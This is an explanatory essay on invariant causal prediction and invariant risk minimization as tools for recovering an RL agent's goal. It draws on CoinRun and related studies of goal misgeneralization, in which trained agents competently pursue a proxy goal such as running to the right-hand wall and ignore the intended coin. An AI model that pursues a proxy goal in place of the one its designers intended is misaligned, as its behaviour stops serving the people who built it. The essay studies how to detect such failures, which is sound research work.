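# Invariant causal prediction and invariant risk minimization as ways to identify an agent's goal

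## Why stability across environments might reveal a goal

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) and invariant risk minimization (IRM) are statistical methods for learning from data collected in several settings. Both look for features whose relation to some quantity of interest stays the same across settings, because such a relation is more likely to be causal and more likely to hold in unobserved settings. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015) introduced ICP in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* and applied it to gene-perturbation data, among other things. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) introduced IRM in *Invariant Risk Minimization* for tasks such as image recognition. Neither method was developed to identify goals, but AI safety researchers have since run into a problem that looks much like the one these methods address. This raises the question of whether searching for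 stable relations could identify an artificial agent's goal, or help its designers give it the goal they intended.

The standard example is CoinRun, a simple platform game. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play it using reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles. The only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall, so going right earned the same reward as going for the coin. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

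### Goals that coincide in training

An *environment* is a setting with its own data distribution, such as a laboratory condition, a country or a family of game levels. In CoinRun, levels with the coin at the right end form one environment, and levels with the coin in a random place form another. The *intended goal* is the one the designers want the agent to pursue and build the training reward to track, here the coin. The *actual goal* is the one that best explains the agent's behavior, including in new environments. A *proxy goal*, such as going right, earns high reward in training because it coincides with the intended goal there. *Goal misgeneralization* occurs when an agent stays capable in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

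The CoinRun reward was correctly specified, since the agent received it for getting the coin and for nothing else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same example, distinguishes this failure from "goal misspecification", where the goal developers give a system is itself a poor proxy for what they want.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from a plain loss of skill. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot through a landscape full of obstacles. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, which is a capability failure. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it as skilfully as before and accumulated negative reward. It did worse than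 a motionless agent would have done, which is much of the reason safety researchers care about the distinction.

Langosco and colleagues test for this distinction by asking whether an agent's path is more probable if the agent is pursuing one of a range of possible rewards or if it is following a fixed policy with no reward behind it. When the path is more probable under the first explanation but the agent still scores badly, they count the case as goal misgeneralization. Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must have been able to achieve the intended goal in the new environment.

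None of this requires the agent to have anything like a wish. For Shah and colleagues, behaviour is consistent with a goal if an onlooker can view it as doing that task well, so one stretch of behaviour can be consistent with several goals at once. In CoinRun, for example, "go to the tall wall" fits the training levels as well as "go right" does. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, give some evidence that there is often a definite goal to find, at least in small mazes. They trained agents to reach objects of a given colour and shape, then placed each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which it reached first. For each agent, they gave every object a single score. The scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in just under 90 percent of the pairs held back from the fitting, although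 the training had not required the agents to be this consistent. A list of scores is a very minimal kind of goal, but it is a stable fact about an agent that an observer can try to recover.

### Why pooled data hides the difference

Proxies also cause errors in ordinary prediction. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate this with a thought experiment about an image classifier trained to tell cows from camels. Most photographs of cows show green pasture and most of camels show desert, so the classifier learns to label green scenes "cow" and beige scenes "camel". It does well on such pictures but fails on a cow standing on a beach.

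Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization* (ERM), adjusts a model to minimize its average error on the pooled data. The quantity the model predicts, here the label, is the *target variable*. Using the green background lowers the average error in these photographs, and the ERM objective doesn't penalize a feature for being an accident of where the photographers went. The accidental feature is often also easier to learn, since a patch of green is simpler than the outline of an animal. Langosco and colleagues expect that proxy goals, too, are often easier to learn, because they may depend on simpler features than the intended goal or may supply reward more often.

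The data may still contain evidence that the background is an unreliable feature. Suppose the photographs come from two countries, and that 80 percent of the cows stand on green pasture in the first and 90 percent in the second. Comparing the two sets shows that the link between cows and grass changes, while cows have the same shape in both. The background is an *unstable feature*, one whose relation to the target variable changes between environments. If the two sets are mixed in equal parts, the figure becomes 85 percent and the variation can no longer be detected.

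Researchers routinely mix data in this way. Arjovsky and colleagues give the example of MNIST, a widely used set of handwritten digits. Its compilers took the digits from an older collection, in which different people had written under different conditions, and shuffled them so that the training and test sets would contain similar mixtures of writers. Most learning algorithms assume that the two sets are alike, and shuffling makes them more so, but it also discards the information about what stays the same across writers.

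Keeping the sources separate helps only if they differ in the right respect. For example, it's safe to infer from CoinRun's design that however you split the original training levels into two groups, going right earns the same reward as getting the coin in both.

### Causes, interventions and autonomy

Statisticians use a *structural equation model* to say which differences matter. In this kind of causal model, each variable is computed from its *causal parents* (the variables that directly cause it) plus independent noise. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example with three variables. The first, the cause, is a random number. The second, the target, equals the cause plus some noise. The third, the effect, equals the target plus a little noise of its own.

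An *intervention* changes how one or more of the variables are generated, and so turns one environment into another. For example, it might hold the effect at a constant value whatever the target does, or make the cause more variable. *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) models a gene knockout experiment by replacing the equation for that gene and leaving the other equations unchanged.

The best rule for predicting the target from the cause alone is that the target equals the cause, and this holds in every environment Arjovsky and colleagues allow. The rule is therefore an *invariant predictor*, meaning that it is optimal, given the features it uses, in every environment considered. The best rule for predicting the target from the effect alone multiplies the effect by a number that depends on the environment. In the paper's two training environments, the variance of the cause and the variance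 of the noise in the target are both 10 or both 20, and the paper's formula gives multipliers of about 0.95 and 0.98, respectively.

This difference causes trouble only when a regression can use both variables. The regression then gives the effect a coefficient above 0.9 and the cause a coefficient below 0.1, because the effect follows the target so closely. This is the most accurate linear rule in either training environment. But if someone fixes the effect at one million, the prediction is off by more than 900,000, while the rule based on the cause predicts as accurately as before.

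Peters and colleagues state the general principle behind this. Given the values of all of a target variable's direct causes, the target's distribution does not change when someone intervenes on other variables in the system, provided that nobody intervenes on the target itself. (The example above does not strictly meet this condition because the noise in the target also changes, which alters the scatter around the best prediction but not the prediction itself.) The principle can fail if the analyst leaves out a direct cause or replaces one with an indirect cause.

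The idea is much older than either method. The Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo called it "autonomy", a term he credited to a 1938 memorandum by Ragnar Frisch. In his account, a relation has more autonomy the wider the range of possible structures under which it would still hold. Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, gives the example of testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests could yield a very accurate relation between the position of the gas pedal and the car's top speed, good enough to drive by. But the relation doesn't explain the mechanism, and it has little autonomy because it may break down as soon as any working part of the car changes. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a great deal of autonomy because they describe some parts of the car whatever happens in the others.

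He also separates autonomy, which concerns changes that could happen, from observed persistence, which depends on the changes that do happen. In CoinRun training, the relation between going right and collecting the reward was perfectly persistent but had very little autonomy. Nobody could have learned this from the training levels, because the coin was never moved in any of them.

ICP and IRM depend on inferring direct causes from relations that stay stable across environments. Bühlmann (2018) writes in *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* that direct causes have been known to give stable relations since Haavelmo's work in the 1940s, but that the reverse inference, from a stable relation to a cause, received no attention until Peters and colleagues took it up. The reverse inference is weaker because if the environments do not differ, every relation is stable, whether causal or not. A relation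 that stays stable through many changes elsewhere in the system is therefore evidence of a direct cause, and the strength of that evidence depends on what changed. Bühlmann's informal conditions are that a change of environment should not act directly on the target or alter the mechanism that produces it, and that ideally it should shift the variables used for prediction.

Even the forward step is an assumption about the world. A gene knockout can disturb other genes directly, and then replacing a single equation misdescribes the experiment. *Causal Inference* (2025), a comparison of three causal frameworks, warns that real systems do not always have autonomous equations. Haavelmo thought that finding autonomous relations took "intuition and factual knowledge" and called it an art. ICP and IRM can be read as attempts to use data for part of this task.

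The idea looks promising for CoinRun, though applying it there is an inference, not a result from the statistical papers. Touching the coin directly causes the reward. Standing at the right end is at most an indirect cause, since it leads to reward only when the coin is there. Moving the coin breaks the relation between position and reward but not the one between touching the coin and reward.

### The observer's question and the trainer's question

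A goal can enter this scheme in two places. In the first, an observer has a finished agent and wants to know its goal. The target variable is then the agent's behaviour, and the observer looks for the features of the world that the behaviour follows across environments. Langosco and colleagues did something like this by hand. To test whether an agent's goal was "go right" or "go to the wall", they built levels where it could pass through the end wall, and the agent kept going right.

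The observer's task is a form of *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Researchers in this field have long known that different rewards can explain the same behaviour equally well, and Langosco and colleagues draw a parallel between this problem and goal misgeneralization.

A trainer, by contrast, wants to know whether training on several environments can instil the intended goal. The target variable is then the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across diverse environments might help a model learn the true cause of its reward. Arjovsky and colleagues end their paper with an invented conversation between two students, one of whom wonders about treating reinforcement learning episodes as environments. Each suggestion is about a sentence long and has no experiment to support it.

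Later work defines the trainer's problem more precisely. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, call a level "non-distinguishing" if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true one. Training on such a level never penalizes an agent for pursuing the proxy optimally. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove a related lemma for sets of environments. They call a set ambiguous between two goals if both have the same optimal policies in every environment in it. Suppose a set is ambiguous between the intended goal and another that leads to very bad results elsewhere. If the training method can return any agent that is fully capable on the set, it could return one that pursues the wrong goal in new environments. The lemma doesn't establish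 how likely this is. It also leaves room for methods that favour some capable agents over others. An invariance requirement would be one way to do this, but it too needs environments in which the two goals have different optimal policies.

An observer can obtain such environments more easily than a trainer, because the observer only needs to build a level and watch the agent, while the trainer also needs a reward that is correct in that level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues explicitly assume that the reward is correct, and concede that in practice it may be wrong in these unusual environments.

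Answering one question doesn't necessarily answer the other. An observer may establish that an agent runs to the right but be unable to change that. A trainer may get a system to predict reward from its stable cause and still end up with an agent that acts on something else. Agents trained in CoinRun showed a hint of this gap between predicting reward and choosing actions. They had one component that estimated future reward and another that chose actions. Langosco and colleagues found that the first gave its highest estimates at the wall, whether or not a coin was there, while the second moved the agent straight through the wall and onwards.

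## How invariant causal prediction selects stable predictors

ICP takes a target variable, Y, and candidate variables measured with it in several environments, and returns the candidates it can identify as causal parents of Y. The procedure is the same whether Y is the activity of a gene, an agent's reward or an agent's behaviour. The returned set often omits some parents and is sometimes empty, but the analyst can cap the probability that it includes a non-parent.

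### The assumption and the tests

Peters and colleagues assume that a single linear equation for Y holds in every environment:

Y = Xγ∗ + ε

Here X is the list of candidate variables, γ∗ is a list of coefficients and ε is noise. (The full version adds a constant.) Many of the coefficients may be zero, and the variables with non-zero coefficients form the true set, S∗. The coefficients and the distribution of the noise must be the same in every environment. Within each environment, the noise must be independent of the variables in S∗. The candidate variables can have any distribution, and it can differ between environments.

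In a linear structural equation model, the parents of Y satisfy this assumption as long as no environment includes an intervention on Y, even though the assumption isn't stated in terms of causes.

Since the analyst doesn't know S∗, ICP tests every subset S of the candidates, including the empty set. The null hypothesis is that S could be the true set. Under this hypothesis, a regression of Y on the variables in S would have the same coefficients and the same distribution of residuals (the gaps between the actual and predicted values of Y) in every environment.

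Peters and colleagues offer two tests of this. The first leaves out one environment, fits the regression to all the others, and checks whether its errors in the omitted environment are larger than chance would explain. It repeats this for each environment and rejects S if any comparison fails. The second, which is faster, fits one regression to the pooled data and checks whether the residuals have the same mean and variance in each environment as in the rest. ICP then returns the variables that appear in every accepted set.

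In one illustration, Y has the parents X₂ and X₃, and the second environment changes how X₃ is generated. ICP rejects every set of predictors except {X₂, X₃} and {X₂, X₃, X₄}. It rejects {X₄} because the variance of the residuals differs between environments, even though the regression coefficients are similar. The intersection of the two accepted sets is {X₂, X₃}, which correctly identifies Y's parents.

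ICP must take the intersection because a set can be stable without being the set of parents. Once you know the values of all the parents, a variable that isn't a direct or indirect effect of Y (a descendant) adds no information about Y, so adding it to the parents leaves the set stable. Patel (2026), in *What Environment Invariance Identifies*, proves that under two conditions on the environments, the stable sets are exactly those that contain all the parents of Y and none of its descendants. The parents are therefore the smallest stable set, but usually not the only one. In simulations with eight random models, Patel's test accepted sets containing the parents and one other non-descendant at least 92 percent of the time.

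The faster test can also accept sets that aren't stable. *Convex Mixed-Integer Programming for Invariant Predictions from Multi-environment Data* (Zhang, Mazumder and Taeb, 2026) gives an example in which X₁ is the only parent of Y and X₂ is a noisy copy of X₁. The variance of X₁ is 1 in the first environment and 4 in the second, while the variance of the copying noise is 4 and then 1. Regressing Y on X₂ gives a coefficient of 0.2 in the first environment and 0.8 in the second, so the relation is unstable. But the pooled regression has a coefficient of 0.5, and its residuals have the same distribution in both environments. The faster test therefore accepts {X₂} as well as {X₁}, and because the two sets share no variables, ICP returns the empty set. Comparing coefficients fitted separately in each environment would reveal the instability.

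### Why false parents are rare

Accepting too many sets, as in that example, costs ICP true parents but never adds false ones. This follows from the proof of its main guarantee, which takes three lines:

1. The null hypothesis is true for S∗, so a valid test at level α accepts S∗ with probability at least 1 − α.
2. Whenever the test accepts S∗, it is one of the sets that ICP intersects, and an intersection lies inside each of its members.
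3. The output therefore lies inside S∗ with probability at least 1 − α.

ICP may run thousands of tests, and statisticians normally have to correct for that. ICP needs no such correction because only the test of S∗ has to be right. If that test accepts S∗, the output contains only predictors in S∗, even if other tests give wrong results.

Peters and colleagues tested the guarantee on simulated data from 100 settings, with 1,000 data sets in each. ICP kept the rate of false selections within its 5 percent limit, while the error rates of all the rival methods reached 40 percent or more. ICP was less successful at finding the complete set of parents, doing best in 23 of the 100 settings, compared with 54 for LiNGAM, a method that exploits non-normal noise.

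The guarantee is also easy to satisfy, since a procedure that always returned the empty set would never name a false parent. How many true parents ICP finds depends on the environments.

### What the environments have to reveal

With a single environment, ICP returns the empty set, apart from occasional test errors. The null hypothesis for the empty set is that Y has the same distribution in every environment, which is trivially true when there is only one. ICP therefore accepts the empty set, so the intersection of all accepted sets is empty. The same happens with any number of environments if the distribution of Y doesn't change between them.

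With unlimited data, adding an environment can enlarge the set of parents that ICP identifies but never shrink it. Each null hypothesis must then hold in one more environment, so ICP may reject more sets but can't accept any it had already rejected. Intersecting fewer sets gives the same result or a larger one, and the result stays within S∗ as long as the assumption also holds in the new environment. With limited data, however, dividing the same observations among more environments leaves fewer in each and weakens the tests.

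ICP can miss a parent even when the environments differ a good deal. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, Y has the parents X₁ and X₃, and X₃ depends on X₂. One environment has no intervention, one has an intervention on X₁, and one has an intervention on X₂. The relation between X₂ and X₃ is the same in all three, so X₂ can stand in for X₃, much as reaching the right-hand wall stands in for touching the coin in CoinRun. Six sets are stable, each containing X₁ and at least one of X₂ and X₃. Only X₁ is in all six, so ICP would correctly report X₁ but leave out X₃. Finding X₃ as well would require an environment that disturbed the link from X₂ to X₃.

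Peters and colleagues prove that ICP can identify every parent in a linear model with normally distributed noise if any one of three conditions holds:

- For each variable except Y, some environment fixes that variable alone, at a value other than its usual mean.
- For each variable except Y, some environment disturbs that variable alone, by changing the mean or variance of its noise.
- There are just two environments, and the second rescales or shifts the noise of all the variables except Y at once, by independent random amounts.

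The proof for the first condition shows why separate interventions help. Suppose a stable set lacks one of Y's parents. Its residuals must then depend on at least one candidate variable, as well as on the noise in Y. Of the variables they depend on, take the "youngest", meaning one that doesn't influence any of the others. Some environment fixes only this variable, at an unusual value. That shifts the mean of the residuals, and nothing else in them changes to offset the shift, so the set can't be stable.

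These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and a second theorem requires far less. Suppose every other parent of Y directly influences the youngest parent. Then one environment with an intervention on the youngest parent, together with an undisturbed environment, is enough to identify all the parents. The analyst doesn't need to know which variable was disturbed. The theorem holds for generic models, meaning that it fails only for coefficients and noise variances that a random draw would produce with probability zero.

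Peters and colleagues give an example of such tuning. Y is the sum of X₂, X₃ and noise, and X₃ equals −X₂ plus its own noise, which has the same distribution as X₂. In the undisturbed environment, the two effects of X₂ on Y cancel out, so Y equals the noise in X₃ plus its own noise. A second environment sets X₂ to 0, which leaves this formula for Y unchanged. A third sets X₃ to 0, so Y equals X₂ plus its own noise, and X₂ has the same distribution as the noise it replaces. Because Y has the same distribution in all three environments, ICP accepts the empty set and identifies no parents, even though the experimenters intervened on both. Each intervention set its variable to its usual mean. If the experimenters had set X₃ to 1, the mean of Y would have risen by 1 and ICP would have rejected the empty set.

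The choice of which variable to intervene on matters, as well as the value it is set to. Intervening on descendants of Y only helps to rule them out as parents, and intervening on a variable unrelated to all the others is useless. Patel gives two separate conditions for the proof about stable sets. The environments must expose as unstable every set that contains a descendant of Y, and every set that lacks a parent of Y. The second condition can fail even when the interventions reach the parents. If the effect of the parents on Y levels off at high values, a large shift in one parent can push Y onto the flat part of the curve, where changes in the other parents no longer have a visible effect. When Patel simulated a failure of this condition, the average overlap between the output and the true parents fell from 0.41 to 0.03, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The output was close to the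 empty set, which is safer than naming the wrong variables.

An analyst can create environments without an experiment by splitting the data on any variable that Y does not influence, and the guarantee still holds. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American school pupils, where the target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. They put pupils who lived within 10 miles of a four-year college in one environment and the rest in the other. ICP accepted 1,565 of the 8,192 possible sets of predictors. Only the pupil's test score and whether the father lacked a college degree had a clear effect across all the accepted sets. This result is plausible, but there was no way to check it.

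### A test on yeast genes

Peters and colleagues could check their results in a second application, to the activity of 6,170 yeast genes. One environment consisted of 160 samples of ordinary yeast, and the other pooled 1,479 samples from strains that each lacked one gene. If ICP identified gene A as a cause of gene B, and the data included a strain without gene A, the researchers could check gene B's activity in that strain.

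To keep this check independent of the data used to find causes, they divided the deletion strains into three blocks and tested whether gene A was a cause using only the two blocks that didn't contain its deletion. They left out any strain in which the target gene was missing, since that would be an intervention on Y. For each target, a standard regression method first picked ten candidate genes, and ICP then tested sets of up to three. They set the significance level so that, if the assumptions held, the chance of any false claim in the whole analysis would be 1 percent. They dropped any target for which no set fitted reasonably well.

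The researchers counted a claim as correct if deleting gene A moved the activity of gene B into the top or bottom 1 percent of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2 percent of random pairs meet this standard. Of the eight ICP claims that could be checked, six were correct. Several other methods each had at most two correct among their eight strongest claims, which lucky guessing could match.

The result held up only partly when Peters and colleagues changed the details. With a different method for picking the ten candidates, five of eight claims were correct. With a looser requirement on fit, ICP made more claims, but only 9 of 21 were correct. With the slower test and the original settings, three of four were correct. These success rates are all well above chance. But eight claims is very few for 6,170 possible targets, and two apparent errors would be unlikely if the chance of making any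 error were 1 percent. Peters and colleagues think some assumptions were probably violated, though they note that a deletion may have disturbed other genes directly, or that their check may have misclassified a true effect. The check also doesn't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones.

### Changes in how the target arises

The assumption that no environment intervenes on Y is easy to verify for gene deletions but hard to verify in many other settings. If an environment does change how Y arises, usually no set of variables is stable, and ICP returns nothing. When only a few environments do this, Peters and colleagues suggest accepting a set if it is stable in all but a fixed number of environments. The analyst does not have to know which environments to leave out.

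Mey and Castro (2024), in *Invariant Causal Prediction with Local Models*, go further and let the coefficients differ across environments. Their example is a search for the causes of a disease using data from several countries. The quality of health care may change how strongly each risk factor affects the outcome, so one equation would not fit every country. Their method, localized ICP, fits a separate regression in each environment and requires only that the noise in Y has the same distribution everywhere.

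This works because leaving out a parent changes the residuals. If a set contains all the parents, the residuals are just noise, with the same variance in every environment. If the set lacks a parent, the residuals also contain that parent's contribution, which grows or shrinks with its coefficient. Localized ICP rejects the set if the smallest and largest residual variances across environments are too far apart. It thus uses the changes in coefficients that make ordinary ICP fail to detect missing parents. Mey and Castro prove that with two environments, under mild conditions, the method can identify all the parents for almost all values of the coefficients and noise variances.

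Simulations with varying coefficients and six candidates, two of them parents, ran each method 300 times. Ordinary ICP missed a parent in 96.7 percent of runs, compared with 3.3 percent for localized ICP, but it named a false parent in under 1 percent. With constant coefficients and 99 of 100 environments alike, localized ICP's extra flexibility wasn't needed, and it missed a parent in 70.3 percent of runs, compared with 50.3 percent for ordinary ICP. When the noise had more extreme values than localized ICP's test assumes, its rate of false parents sometimes exceeded the 10 percent limit.

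### Hidden causes and curved relations

A hidden cause of Y causes no problem if it is unrelated to the observed parents and no environment changes it, because it then acts as part of the noise. A confounder, which is a hidden variable that influences both Y and one of its observed parents, is harder to handle because it makes the noise depend on that parent. The true set of parents may then fail the invariance test.

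If every other set fails too, ICP returns no predictors and the guarantee still holds. But if another set passes, ICP can return a variable that is not a parent of Y. Peters and colleagues give an example in which X₂ is the only observed parent of Y, but ICP rejects {X₂} and accepts {X₁} and {X₁, X₂}. It therefore returns X₁, which influences Y only indirectly. They prove that with unlimited data, and as long as no causal effects cancel exactly, the output may include indirect causes of Y but never its effects. Including indirect causes might not matter to a biologist, but it would matter to someone trying to distinguish a goal from a step towards it.

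One version of ICP allows for confounders, as long as the environments don't alter the hidden variables. It drops the requirement that noise and parents be independent, and looks for any coefficients that give the residuals the same distribution in every environment. The guarantee still holds, but ordinary regression can't find these coefficients, and the time a brute-force search takes grows exponentially with the number of predictors. *Causal invariance in graphical models with latent variables* (2026) proposes a method for cases where some parents are unobserved, and gives examples in which it recovers causal parents.

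The linearity assumption is easier to drop in theory than in practice. The general method requires the distribution of Y, given the variables in S, to be the same in every environment, and the proof of the guarantee carries over unchanged. But that proof assumes a valid test, and Patel's experiments show that one can be hard to design. With a nominal error rate of 5 percent, one natural design wrongly rejected the true parents in 49 percent of runs on linear data, and another did so in all of them. The design Patel finally chose had error rates between 6 and 9 percent.

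These errors come from the interventions, which shift the predictors, so data from different environments can cover different ranges. A test can then register this difference in range as a difference in how Y responds. Large differences between environments make stability informative, but they also make some of the tests unreliable. Patel tried to build a benchmark from real data, but the tests lost their calibration there too.

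Weak tests cause the opposite problem: they accept too many sets, which can leave the intersection empty. In a simulation with 1,000 candidates and four parents, Patel first narrowed the candidates to ten. At a sample size of 500, the test accepted an average of 25 of the 210 four-variable sets and 0.8 of the ten single-variable sets, and the intersection was empty. At a sample size of 2,000, it accepted four of the four-variable sets and no single-variable sets, and the intersection contained some of the parents and no other variables.

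### The number of subsets

With p candidates there are 2ᵖ subsets to test. This is manageable for the 13 attributes in the school data, but a full search for the causes of one yeast gene would involve 2⁶¹⁶⁹ sets. Limiting the search to ten candidate genes and sets of up to three left 176. Shortcuts like this weaken the guarantee a little, because the initial selection may discard a true parent. ICP can also stop as soon as the accepted sets have no predictor in common, but this saves time only when the final result is the empty set.

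No shortcut is likely to work in every case. In *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025) study a simplified version of the problem, with only two environments and all variances and covariances known exactly. The task is to decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both environments. They prove that this is NP-hard. This means that if a method could always solve it in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, a huge class of other problems could also be solved in polynomial time, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

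The proof translates a standard logic puzzle into a pair of environments. In the puzzle, you choose true or false for each statement in a list to satisfy a set of clauses. Each solution corresponds to a stable set, so a fast method for finding stable sets would also solve the puzzles quickly. Finding stable sets remains hard when the data are rich enough to identify the true set, and when stability has to hold for the whole distribution, as in ICP. Gu and colleagues conclude that finding stable predictors is fundamentally harder than finding a small set of correlated ones, for which fast approximate methods still predict reasonably well.

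This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't rule out methods that do well on typical problems. Gu and colleagues propose one such method, which penalizes each variable according to how much including it makes the predictions vary between environments. It finds the true coefficients quickly if the relations among the variables have a simple enough structure.

Zhang and colleagues keep the search exact but organize it by candidate, looking for the most stable set that leaves each one out. If even that set is clearly unstable, the candidate must belong to every stable set and is therefore a parent. This takes one optimization problem per candidate, and the solver can discard groups of sets without examining each one. When it finishes, it can certify that no better set exists. This matters for error control because a search that missed a stable set could wrongly conclude that a variable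 belongs to all of them. In their experiments, the method found more parents than ICP while keeping false discoveries under control. Exact solving time still rises quickly with the number of candidates. A faster approximate search gave almost the same estimates in a related prediction task, but it provides no certificate on its own.

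## What the methods would be predicting when the object is a goal

A researcher could use ICP to look for the intended goal by taking the reward as the target, or for the actual goal by taking the agent's behaviour as the target. Researchers have published methods close to each, but apparently nobody has compared the two answers. The CoinRun calculations that follow use invented numbers and are inferences from how ICP works, not reported results.

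### Reward as the target

Suppose a researcher records three things about each run of a game like CoinRun: whether the agent touched the coin, whether it reached the wall at the right-hand end, and whether it received a reward. The reward comes if and only if the agent touches the coin. (In the real game, touching the coin ends the level. Here the run continues, so the agent can do both.)

The researcher starts with two sets of levels, both with the coin next to the wall. In the easy levels, the agent reaches the coin and the wall in 90 percent of runs. In the hard levels, which have more enemies, it does so in 70 percent. ICP tests four sets of candidates: the empty set, the coin, the wall, and the pair. The empty set fails because the reward is more common in the easy levels. The coin passes because the agent gets a reward whenever it touches the coin and never otherwise. The same is true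 of reaching the wall in these levels, so the wall passes too, as does the pair. The three passing sets have no variable in common, so ICP returns nothing.

In some additional levels, the coin is somewhere else. The agent reaches the wall in 90 percent of runs on these levels and touches the coin in 40 percent, and the two events are independent. Among runs that reach the wall, the share with a reward falls from 100 percent to 40 percent, so the wall alone fails the invariance test. The coin still predicts the reward perfectly, with or without the wall. The passing sets are now the coin and the pair, and ICP returns their intersection, which is the coin.

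The hard levels can be needed to rule out the empty set, even though they never separate the coin from the wall. Suppose the agent had happened to touch the moved coin in 90 percent of runs. The reward would then have been equally common in the easy levels and the moved-coin levels. Without the hard levels, the empty set would have passed the invariance test, and ICP would have returned nothing even though the wall had failed.

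*Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses ICP with reward as the target, though the aim is to train agents that cope with new environments. The environments share the same underlying states and reward rule but look different, as when someone moves a robot's sensors or changes the lighting. The method first finds the causal parents of the reward. It then treats each parent as a new target, looks for the variables that cause it one time step earlier, and continues until it finds no new ones. The final answer combines the results of many ICP runs, and a false parent in any of them would make it wrong, so the method divides the permitted error rate by the number of variables.

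The later rounds add the indirect causes of reward because an agent has to anticipate future rewards as well as the present one. The paper's example is CartPole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting future rewards also requires the two velocities. For identifying the intended goal, only the first round is useful, because it stops at the direct causes of reward. In the coin game, the later rounds would add the enemies, the gaps and the agent's speed, which all affect whether the agent gets the coin but are not what the designers want it to get.

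Someone also has to supply the moved-coin levels. *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions* (2020) proposes having the agent do part of this job. The method fits a causal model to the agent's past runs, gives the agent a special reward for actions that would expose false links in the model, and refits the model to the new data. This can help only if the agent's actions can separate the candidates, so it wouldn't help in CoinRun, where the agent can't move the coin.

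### Behaviour as the target

Suppose the trained agent always heads for the wall. A natural target variable is the place where its run ends, with the positions of the coin and the wall as candidate predictors. Suppose also that the agent completes every run considered here, and that hard levels are longer on average than easy ones. The coin and the wall are in the same place in both easy and hard levels, so the endpoint matches both and ICP returns nothing. In levels where the coin has been moved, the endpoint still matches the wall but no longer matches the coin, so ICP returns the wall.

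| Candidates | Reward, easy and hard levels | Reward, all levels | Endpoint, all levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Coin | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Wall | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Coin and wall | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| ICP returns | Nothing | Coin | Wall |

ICP can identify the wall only if the levels differ in length. If every level had been equally long, the agent would have ended every run in the same place. The empty set would then have passed the invariance test, so ICP would have returned nothing. Moving the coin can show that the agent isn't after the coin, but showing that it is after the wall requires moving the wall.

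The choice of which behaviour to measure also matters. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in *CoinRun* on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. It got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels, but a simple policy that kept moving right, with random jumps and ducks, got it in 55.50 percent. Most of the trained agent's coins were therefore probably just in its way, and its score is weak evidence that it had partly learned the intended goal. In one level, it jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin visible behind it. The agent's endpoint is a better target to predict than the number of coins because it is less sensitive to accidental pickups.

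The nearest published method comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert's recorded behaviour. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (Bica, Jarrett and van der Schaar, 2023) takes the expert's action as the target and looks for its causal parents across environments. A driver's actions, for instance, should depend on the car and the road but not on the scenery. The method trains neural networks to separate the features that affect the expert's actions from those that only accompany them, rather than testing sets of variables.

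They assume that the data include everything that influences the expert's actions, and that the environments differ only through interventions on variables that are not causal parents of those actions. Checking the second assumption requires already knowing the agent's goal, because moving the coin satisfies it if the agent is after the wall and violates it if the agent is after the coin. ICP has no such restriction, and its theorems on finding every parent rely on interventions on the parents themselves.

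### Comparing the two answers

If the reward follows the coin but the behaviour follows the wall in the same environments, this suggests goal misgeneralization. If both follow the coin, the agent has probably learned the intended goal, as far as those environments can show. If none of the candidates has a stable relation to the behaviour, the cause may be a capability failure, as with an agent that has memorized a series of moves and fails when it starts from somewhere else.

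Langosco and colleagues tried their own test for this distinction in a small grid world, where they could calculate how probable a path would be for an agent heading to any given square. One policy went to where the goal had been in training and ignored the goal's new position. The test gave a probability of 0.9999 that this policy was goal-directed. It gave a probability of 0.07 for another policy, which had memorized a route and moved at random everywhere else. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments. Comparing the two ICP results would be easier, because it doesn't require a model of how an agent with each possible goal would act, but the results would also be easier to misread.

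A stable predictor of behaviour need not be a goal. The simple policy that Armstrong and colleagues used as a baseline also ends at the wall whenever it completes a level, so ICP would give the same result for it as for the trained agent. The trained agent seems to differ in that it has learned to get past enemies and holes on the way. ICP cannot show whether an agent reaches the same outcome by different routes when something blocks it, so that evidence has to come from elsewhere.

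An empty result is also ambiguous. If several sets pass but have no variable in common, the environments haven't separated the candidates. If every set fails, nothing on the list has a stable relation to the behaviour. Only the second case hints at a capability failure, and even then the agent may be capable but have a goal that differs between environments, or pursue a feature that the list leaves out. The researcher therefore needs to look at which sets passed, not just at their intersection.

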